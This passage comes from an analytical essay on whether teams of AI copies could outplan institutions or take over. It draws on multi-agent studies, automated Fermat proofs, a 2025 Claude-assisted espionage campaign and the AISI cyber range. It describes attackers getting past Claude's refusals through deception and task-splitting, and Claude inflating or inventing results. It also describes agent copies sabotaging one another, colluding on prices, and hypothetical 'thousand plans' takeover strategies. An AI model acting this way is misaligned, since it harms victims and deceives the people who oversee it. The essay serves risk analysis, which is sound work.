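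Discussion doesn't remove the bias either. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of three small models estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph, then try to agree in a chat. When the three models came from different companies, the agreed estimate had about 16 percent less squared error than the average of their first guesses. Discussion brought no detectable gain in groups made up of three copies of one model, regardless of which company made it. The same happened when the groups reviewed research papers.

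In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) found the same contrast with larger models on 202 forecasting questions. Three different models improved by about 4 percent after reading one another's reasoning, while three copies of one model became slightly worse, though that decline could be due to chance.

However, different models are not always better than copies. In three of the four tasks that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried, the best single model beat the mixed group. But it is hard to know in advance which model will be best. Google's model was the best at counting disks and forecasting World Cup matches, but the worst at spotting sabotage by an AI agent.

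### What an opponent gains

Shared bias matters more when an opponent is looking for it. If a false report has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one analyst, it would fool all five of a group of independent analysts about 0.2 percent of the time. If the analysts are copies of one model and the report exploits a weakness they share, it could fool all five nearly 30 percent of the time, and adding a thousand more copies would hardly change that.

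An opponent might also be able to rehearse a deception. Anyone with access to the same model can try a hundred false reports on a private copy and send only the one that worked. This isn't possible with a human general, who would remember the earlier attempts. Keeping the model secret would prevent such rehearsal, so the risk is greatest for a system built on a model that anyone can download or rent.

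Spiro compares this weakness to that of a single crop variety, which one disease can destroy across every field. The analogy is reasonable, except that an operator who discovers a trick can warn every copy at once, while a planted crop can't change. Copies also vary a little at random, so one of them may notice the fraud and alert the others, though how well this would work depends on whether they listen.

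Using different models should make deception harder. In the sabotage task, three different models read records of an AI agent's work and rated how suspicious it looked. In 19 of the 25 cases with hidden sabotage, pooling the ratings groups agreed on after discussion was more accurate than pooling individual ratings. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did not try this task with copies of one model, so they did not directly test whether copies are easier to fool.

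### Different information and roles

Human advisers differ partly because they have read different reports and hold different jobs. An operator could also give copies of a model different reports and jobs, which might make up for their shared weights.

Giving copies of a model different roles seems to help only a little. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had up to 16 small models vote on answers to seven tests. Identical copies averaged at most 65.5 percent. Different roles, such as expert mathematician or careful logician, raised this to 66.0 percent. Mixing three different models raised it to 71.5 percent, and mixing both models and roles raised it to 76.9 percent. Two agents with different models and roles did better than 16 identical copies. These models are far smaller than today's best, which may play a role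 more convincingly. But Kohli found that rewording the instructions barely changed how closely models' errors matched. The characters in the early war games also mostly agreed with one another, whatever their descriptions.

Giving the copies different information should help more, because a fact that only one copy has can correct a mistake they share, provided that copy passes it on. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using 65 puzzles and 15 models. In one puzzle, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they all know favor the wrong place, and each agent also has one fact of its own, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. They can find the right answer only by combining these facts.

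A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 30.1 percent for groups with the facts spread among them. The agents tended to discuss what everyone already knew and to agree too early. They did not consider that another agent might know something they didn't. Larger groups gained less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

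This failure has a fairly simple remedy. Li and colleagues asked each agent to share one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, and later to summarize the evidence before voting. On 18 of the puzzles, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4 to 80 percent, and the scores of two Gemini models to more than 70 percent. The reply therefore works if someone designs the exchange well. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also reports that agents with separate evidence follow one another less than agents that all see the same evidence.

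Schneider and Schramm found no such benefit when they gave each copy different background information for its forecasts. Their test is weak evidence about sharing facts, though, because the extra information did not improve the forecasts even before the discussion.

### Institutions have blind spots too

Copies that share errors can still win if they do better than their opponents, whose staff often went to the same schools and read the same reports. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of separate institutions sent case forecasts to a hub run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but their models varied much less than the number of institutions suggested. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the models fell into a few families, and the errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95.

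Human groups also fail to share what they know. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many experiments in which groups spent much more time on facts everyone had than on facts only one member had. Li and colleagues also gave three of their puzzles to people. After discussion, 39 percent chose correctly, compared with 60 percent when people had all the facts from the start. The gap was much larger for GPT-4.1, at 23 percent compared with 73 percent.

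AI agents may also follow a crowd more readily than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared agents that could see one another's recommendations with people in an older experiment who could see how often others had downloaded each song. The agents strayed from their independent judgment about nine times as far as people did when this information was displayed subtly, and four times as far when it was displayed prominently. These ratios are rough because the two groups did different tasks. Models that reason before answering were less affected.

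Most of this evidence suggests that institutions share blind spots, but fewer than copies of a model do. Models and institutions may also have the same blind spots. Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects and found that how much the models overestimated in each subject closely matched how much people had before ChatGPT appeared (a correlation of 0.87, though with only five subjects this could be luck). On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. If a model learned its mistakes from people, its human opponents may be poorly placed to notice and exploit them.

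An institution that relies on the same model as its attacker would lose some of its advantage in variety. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's release and found none, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

### Similarity as an aid to coordination

Some decisions have no single right answer but require everyone to choose the same one. For example, two copies of a model that lose contact may need to pick the same meeting place or the same moment to act. If each copy picks option i with probability p_i, the chance that they match is the sum of the squares, Σp_i². With five equally likely options, the chance is 20 percent. If the model picks one option 90 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other four, the chance is about 81 percent. Copies can therefore act together without communicating more easily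 when they choose consistently, although the same consistency makes them poor at correcting one another.

The clearest evidence comes from the game Diplomacy. Copies of DORA, a program that taught itself to play, worked together very well, but a single copy did badly among players with other habits. DORA was small and specialized, so this is only suggestive evidence about language models.

This kind of coordination also requires the copies to see the same situation. A copy that knows the bridge is closed can't assume that the others will avoid it too. Copies can handle such differences badly. In the puzzles of Li and colleagues, they often agreed easily but on the wrong choice. Opponents can also predict copies more easily, especially if they can ask the same model what it would do.

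An operator could try to get the benefits of both by having several different models choose a plan and copies of one model carry it out. This would work better for a company or a government than for an AI system acting on its own. Karnofsky expected AI systems to cooperate against people partly because similar training would make them alike. Advisers that differ more from an AI system are likely to give it more useful advice, but there is less reason to expect them to share its goals.

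## A thousand agents on one proof, and agent teams on other tasks

The mistakes that copies share matter much less when a checker outside the model catches them. A checker is an easy and reliable way to tell whether a proposed answer is right, such as a computer program that verifies a mathematical proof. It lets a team of copies keep the good work and discard the rest. Agent teams have had their greatest successes on tasks with a checker, including two attempts to prove the same famous theorem.

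### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since wanted to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project in 2024 to do this in the programming language Lean, and people expected it to take years.

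In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof that a team of Claude agents had written in August. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote about 6 billion tokens. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from a Columbia University lab. The team succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng designed with his collaborators at Columbia.

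Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. Suppose an agent shows that theorem C follows from A and B. Other agents can then prove A and B simultaneously, without reading the proof of C or each other's work, because the proof of C relies only on the statements of A and B. Agents search the graph for unproved theorems that are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work, and each theorem has a description in ordinary English, so agents can find and reuse existing theorems.

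Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't detect that an agent is trying to prove a false statement. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, also describes one agent finding an error in another's planned proof on the third day, which led the second agent to drop the plan. Evidently, copies working on different things can sometimes correct one another.

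People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. Setting priorities was a tiny part of the work, but the part most like strategy.

The agents were poor at predicting their own progress, and Lean, which could check their proofs, could not check those predictions. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

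The agents also had a known proof to follow. Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that they used a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while his own project follows a more modern proof. Filling in every step is an enormous job, but the agents did not have to discover that the argument works.

### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

Anthropic then repeated the proof with a much larger team of 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

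The agents started with considerable help. They received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it), the definitions those statements use, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. They also received 47 lemmas (smaller results used in proving larger ones) that the first team had already proved. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the rest of the first proof.

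One agent led 999 helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and hand out the parts, and otherwise left the team to organize itself. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database. Each worked on its own version of the project and submitted results to a shared version, where a program graded them. The lead got 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

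When the agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so it gave each agent in the larger team a separate virtual machine.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
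| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Team's output per second | 6,300 tokens | 19,400 tokens |
| Cost of output at published prices | About $300,000 | About $80,000 |

The last row uses the prices in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, which are $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. In the second run, each agent wrote on average

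2,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 agents × 103,320 seconds) ≈ 19 tokens per second

That is about 70,000 tokens an hour, or $2.80 per agent-hour. The true cost was higher, because customers also pay for the tokens a model reads, and agents reread a lot of text.

Nineteen tokens a second is a little over twice Epoch AI's estimate of how fast people think. No single agent was dramatically faster than a person, so the second run is mainly evidence about the value of copies. At Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per human working day, the team produced about 8,300 days' worth of thought in a little over one day. This overstates how much human work the team replaced, because models often use more tokens than people for the same task.

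The second run was about nine times faster than the first because the team wrote three times as many tokens per second and needed only a third as many in total. If the first team had 50 agents, the second had twenty times as many, so a threefold increase in tokens per second is surprisingly small. The helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check a proof or for another agent to finish a lemma. The internal model in the first run may also have been faster than the one in the second.

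Martin calls the second run a "toy experiment", and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger team, because the model, the tools and the starting material also changed. The drop in tokens probably came more from the better model and the 47 lemmas than from the extra agents, since adding workers seldom reduces the total amount of work. To find out, Anthropic would have to give teams of 50 and 1,000 agents the same model and materials.

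Franzen reports that Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Someone in a hurry can pay for fast mode or run more copies at the ordinary price per token. Copies are cheaper if the work divides well, but fast mode is the better choice if each step has to wait for the one before.

### Many tries and a reliable test

A checker makes repeated tries worthwhile. If each try at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

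1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A thousand copies can make an unlikely success almost certain, but only on problems that a single copy has some chance of solving. A model's average success rate doesn't show which problems those are. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance per try on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. A thousand tries would solve only the first half, although the table suggests that a model averaging 1 percent would solve nearly everything.

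Without a checker, the team may produce the right answer but be unable to identify it. Picking an answer at random leaves the chance of being right at p, and voting usually does worse than that when p is small.

An unreliable checker helps less than one might expect. If it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

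With p at 1 percent, an accepted answer is right 99 percent of the time if the checker passes one wrong answer in 10,000, but only 9 percent of the time if it passes one wrong answer in ten. The number of tries doesn't change these percentages, because more copies produce more right answers and more wrong ones that pass the checker, in the same proportion.

Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem had this problem before computers could check proofs. After a large prize was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year, and only human readers could find the errors. Reviewers had been checking the first version of Wiles's proof for two months when a question from one of them exposed a gap that took him a year to repair.

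The checker matters even more for long chains of work. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. Retrying also helps with plans that have many steps. In the earlier example of 100 steps, each with a 5 percent risk of a dead end, a system that could check each step and make up to three independent tries would complete the plan 99 percent of the time instead of 0.6 percent. This requires that a failed step leave everything as it was.

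Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a false proof only a few lines long. The Lean developers have since fixed the bug, and Anthropic had rechecked its own proof with two other programs. But a thousand agents looking for anything that passes a test will sometimes find a flaw in the test, and a larger team will find it sooner.

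Other large teams have also done well on tasks where answers are relatively easy to test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost $20,000 to produce and could build a working version of Linux. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later. This task is closer to strategy than formalizing a known proof, because nobody had a route to the solution. But people still debate how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to its starting point.

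### Teams and single agents on the same budget

None of these projects compared its team with a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared teams with single agents across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

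The results depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, which divides into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower. These are relative changes, so a single agent's score of 30 would become 54 in the best case and 9 in the worst.

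The team's structure also affected how much it amplified errors. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. When a coordinator checked the results first, the factor fell to 4.4, even though the coordinator was itself a fallible agent.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. If this held for strategy, premises 1 and 3 would be in tension, because the better each copy's judgment, the less a team would add. A later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule rather than a universal law. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 percent of further tests, but those were all programming and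 computer-terminal tasks.

Because the budgets were equal, this is a fair test of how to use a fixed amount of computing. The substitution argument is about a slightly different case, in which a system adds copies and also adds computing for each one. A team whose members each had a full budget would probably have done better than these teams did, though it might still struggle with the planning game, where a second agent can do little until the first has finished.

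Several other studies also found that agents lose efficiency when they work together. *CooperBench* (2026) found that cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents write web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total for the same job kept rising as the team grew. Token counts don't measure the quality of the software, so a larger team might still have been worth the extra tokens.

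### What happens as teams grow

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, looked directly at team size, with 2 to 100 copies of one model in each team. They gave each copy a slice of the data, so that the team could find the answer only by communicating. There were three levels of difficulty:

- Finding the largest number in the data, for which each agent reports one result to a collector.
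- Calculating a running total, for which each agent needs its neighbor's result.
- Sorting all the data, for which any agent may need something from any other.

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, succeeded 62 percent of the time at the first level and 12 percent at the third. Its success rate stayed above 40 percent at the first level even with 100 agents, but it never succeeded at the third level with 50 or more.

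Most of the loss came from coordination. For a single agent with all the data, the third level was only moderately harder than the first. Splitting the data between two copies of GPT-OSS-120B reduced the success rate by 15 to 49 percent relative to the single agent. With 50 copies, the reduction was 80 to 100 percent on the two harder levels. The agents often gathered enough information but failed to combine it correctly.

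One reason is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 and a thousand have 499,500. If one agent leads and the others talk only to it, a thousand agents need just 999 links, but the lead has to keep up with all of them. The second Fermat team avoided this because agents could find tasks in its database without asking anyone.

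A shared store of information isn't enough by itself, though. In most of the SILO-BENCH tests, teams did worse with shared files than with messages. The Fermat agents used much stronger models and had a grader that marked which results everyone could trust. SILO-BENCH counted an agent as successful only if it had the complete answer itself. That is stricter than most organizations need, since a company can act on a good plan even if many of its employees couldn't explain it.

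### Agents in one another's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with newer models. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, while a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

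Per token, the team found about three times as many flaws as the independent agents. But roughly half of the team's finds were outside the areas where the independent agents had to look, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The team's main advantages were its freedom to choose where to search and the tools and specialties its members developed as they went. The model also mattered, since the same kind of team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

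Teams did much worse at a job without a clear test. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace no human player could follow. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Agents running older models wrote hundreds of changes that conflicted with one another and never became part of the game. Most newer models avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

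The agents also made the same choices, as we would expect from copies with correlated errors. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. When many agents make the same choice, a small misjudgment can become a breakdown. When agents had to share a computing system with limited capacity, each tried to get ahead by repeating its request up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

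Stronger models have overcome some of these problems. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions where the facts everyone knew favored the wrong option, much like the evacuation puzzle. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so dividing the information made even the best groups less accurate.

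Copies don't automatically cooperate, either. Anthropic had three copies of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock one another out and write programs to kill one another's work. Among copies of Mythos 5, 98 percent of these conflicts ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had won by force. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended.

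This weakens Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems would work together because similar training makes them alike. A shared goal seems to matter more than shared training. The copies had identical training and still fought when their instructions conflicted, but they cooperated easily when their interests matched. In a pricing game, agents told to maximize their own profits agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when they had no way to talk, they still matched one another's prices to the penny.

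### Which of these a campaign resembles

Some of the work in a campaign against a company or government is like the Fermat proof. An attacker might read all of a company's public filings or look for flaws in all of its software. Both jobs divide easily, and a software flaw can be tested reliably, because an attack program either gets in or doesn't. With enough computing power, a thousand copies could do in a day what would take a small team months.

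The overall plan is more like the planning game or the fantasy game. The attacker can't decide whom to approach second until it sees how the first person reacts, so extra copies can't all start at once. It must also combine what it learns from many places, as in the hardest SILO-BENCH tasks, and often nobody can grade the plan until the campaign is over.

When the Fermat agents split a theorem into parts, Lean checked each part and also checked that the theorem followed from them. A strategist could divide the plan into milestones, such as a signed contract or a promised vote, to make it easier to check. But in a campaign, the claim that three signed contracts will lead to control of the company is a forecast, so a team could reach every milestone and still lose because the plan was wrong.

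Failed tries also cost more. A failed proof wastes some tokens, but a failed bribe may alert the whole institution. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another, each with a chance p of success, and each failure has a chance d of exposing the campaign and ending it. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is only

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

This has the same form as the formula for an unreliable checker. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 10 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has a 9 percent chance of succeeding before it is exposed, however many copies it has. To do better, it needs attempts that are more likely to succeed or a better way to hide its failures, and both depend on judgment.

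The attacker could avoid this limit by making all its attempts at once, before the target can respond to the first failure. Speed and copies reinforce each other here, since a thousand simultaneous attempts with a 1 percent chance each would almost certainly include a success. But so many failures would also almost certainly expose the campaign, so the attacker would need to seek something it could keep after being discovered, such as stolen data. Influence over a board of directors probably wouldn't last, because the board could reverse its decision.

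Institutions may find it harder than attackers to use agent teams, because their departments want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested groups whose members shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each member had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Designating a leader and setting clear priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget. An attacker with a single goal already has both, but a government's ministries would first have to agree on them.

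But defenders also have work that is easy to split among agents and easy to check. They can look for flaws in their own software before an attacker does, and they don't have to hide their failed attempts. Anthropic already uses many independent agents to scan open-source software for flaws.

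## An espionage campaign run largely by AI agents, and how institutions answered

Teams of AI copies are well suited to breaking into computer networks, and spies have already used AI agents to do it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, against about 30 organizations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into "a handful" of them.

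### Hours of machine work, minutes of human work

The attackers' software split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At peak activity, Claude made several requests a second.

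People chose the targets, then stepped in mainly when an intrusion was about to go further, for example to approve the break-in or decide which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a way into a network, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and sorting its contents, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

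| Side | Step | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Choosing targets | People |
| Attackers | Mapping networks and finding weaknesses | Machines |
| Attackers | Approving the break-in | People |
| Attackers | Moving between systems | Machines, with people approving the most sensitive steps |
| Attackers | Searching and sorting data | Machines |
| Attackers | Approving what to take | People |
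| Defenders | Flagging suspicious use | Probably machines |
| Defenders | Working out what had happened | People, with help from Claude |
| Defenders | Banning accounts and warning victims | People |
| Defenders | Removing intruders from victims' networks | Probably people; time unknown |

In the two examples, people worked for only about 3 to 5 percent of the time. An operator who spends ten minutes on an intrusion that takes a little over four hours could supervise about 25 of them at once, as long as they didn't all need approval at the same moment. Anthropic doesn't say how many operators there were, but a small team could have handled 30 targets this way.

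By the speedup formula, faster agents could make an intrusion at most 25 times faster if approvals take 4 percent of the time. The true limit may be lower, because the examples count only the minutes operators spent working, not the time agents spent waiting for them. If an agent finished at midnight and its operator arrived at nine, the intrusion would be delayed by nine hours.

The operators also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

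An agent can quickly discover that a password is false by trying it, but if it misjudges which of a company's directors might accept an offer, the mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

### How far to trust the account

Outside security researchers soon criticized Anthropic's account because it named no victims and included no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm that China was responsible or that Claude did most of the work. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful.

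The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and it depends on what counts as a piece of tactical work. Several requests a second is too fast for a person but ordinary for a scanning program, and the attackers relied mostly on standard open-source security tools. The pace therefore shows that the work was automated, but not how much judgment Claude used.

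Still, the account includes the embarrassing details that strangers tricked Claude into working for them and that Claude then gave them false results. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left these out, so the general outline seems credible, but the percentages are one company's estimate.

### Ten days to respond

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published a report in November, about two months after detecting the campaign, and says it has since improved its systems for spotting such attacks. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began or whether any targets had noticed it themselves.

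In ten days, Claude could complete 60 to 240 rounds of break-in work, at the one to four hours it took per round. The bans must have prevented many of these, but the attackers could work much faster than the defenders responded. The response came too late to prevent intrusions at the handful of organizations the attackers got into. The attackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams, so banning the accounts may not have removed intruders from the victims' networks. The response may have protected some of the other targets, although some of those attacks would probably have failed anyway.

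Whether institutions can adapt in time therefore depends on what the attacker wants, contrary to premise 4's claim that they can't. A ten-day response is too slow to stop data theft, but probably fast enough to undo a company takeover.

Anthropic was also unusually well placed to respond because every agent ran through its service. It could investigate all the intrusions together, which the victims could not do, and cut off the accounts behind them. Karnofsky's point that people can switch off the servers applied here, and having many copies didn't help the attackers because every copy depended on the same company.

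That protection is already getting weaker. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency blames the wide availability of hacking software, combined with cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to other models. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no provider can detect them and cut off their access, so their targets have to detect and block them.

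Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were finding many more software flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements may be about different things, since AI-assisted attacks could become more common without the total number of attacks rising much. The agency's head, Richard Horne, also said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

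### A thousand plans at once

The NCSC stressed in its November warning that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. AI made them faster and more persistent, and let them attack more targets at lower cost. This is close to what the substitution argument predicts, because the attackers gained from trying more things, without a cleverer plan.

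One participant in an online discussion suggested that an entire AI takeover might work this way. People need a simple grand strategy to coordinate around, such as landing an army in northern France. AI systems can keep track of much more at once, so their plan might consist of a thousand plans. The participant, who said they don't play chess, compared this to chess programs, which seem to change their aims from one move to the next while human players stick to one or two ideas. Another person imagined separate plans for every country, and within each country for every group and every candidate to lead it.

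Someone else replied that this assumes planning takes AI agents little effort. Agents built on language models may be particularly weak at planning over the medium term and recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents capable of threatening humanity might therefore need unusual effort to find good plans, and do less planning than people would.

The 2025 campaign fits both views. Claude worked on many targets at once, but the intrusions all went through similar phases. The attackers' own software tracked progress and moved each intrusion to the next phase, while people made the most important decisions. Repeating one simple plan many times required much less planning than carrying out a thousand different plans would.

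The campaign worked because the attackers could benefit from getting in almost anywhere. If "a handful" means four of the 30 targets, the success rate was about 13 percent. An attacker who needed to get into one particular organization would have had only that chance, but with 30 independent chances, getting into at least one was about 99 percent likely.

Many institutional decisions don't have a single weak point like this. To win a vote on a board of twelve, an attacker must persuade seven members. If all the members start out opposed and each attempt has the same 13 percent chance, the chance of winning at least seven is about 1 in 3,700. The true chance could be higher because board members influence one another, but the attacker would still have to find better ways to persuade each member, which takes judgment.

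Plans can also interfere with one another, and a thousand of them need little coordination only while they don't. If one involves bribing an official and another involves winning that official's trust, someone has to notice the conflict and coordinate the two plans.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

More recent evidence, from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), suggests that agents have become much better at planning over several hours. The paper is by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is a simulated company computer network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure.

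AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems but gave them no instructions on how to do it.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Even so, this is clear progress since April, when the best model that AISI had tested got all the way through an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

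Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier test networks. People approved each major step in the 2025 campaign, but nobody did in AISI's test. This result is evidence against the view that agents can't sustain a plan, although hacking gives much quicker feedback than a strategy that takes years.

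Several test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. An important set of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. But unlike a real company's network, the test network had no real users or forgotten old systems, which could have made the test harder because these often give attackers a way in.

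The test's most important omission was an active defense. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to alarms. The models could fail repeatedly without being locked out, so failures used up only time and tokens. The test can't show whether the models would have stayed hidden, or what they would have done if a defender had disconnected the machine they were using.

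It also can't show whether 15 hours is fast enough. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance each hour of finding and stopping the intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have a 20 percent chance of finishing undetected (0.9^15.4), and its fastest run a 57 percent chance. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have only a 1 percent chance. The 10 percent figure is invented, but the example shows how working faster could make up for being worse at hiding. That would support premise 2, unless faster work also sets off more alarms. In the 2025 campaign, sustained activity eventually gave the attackers away.

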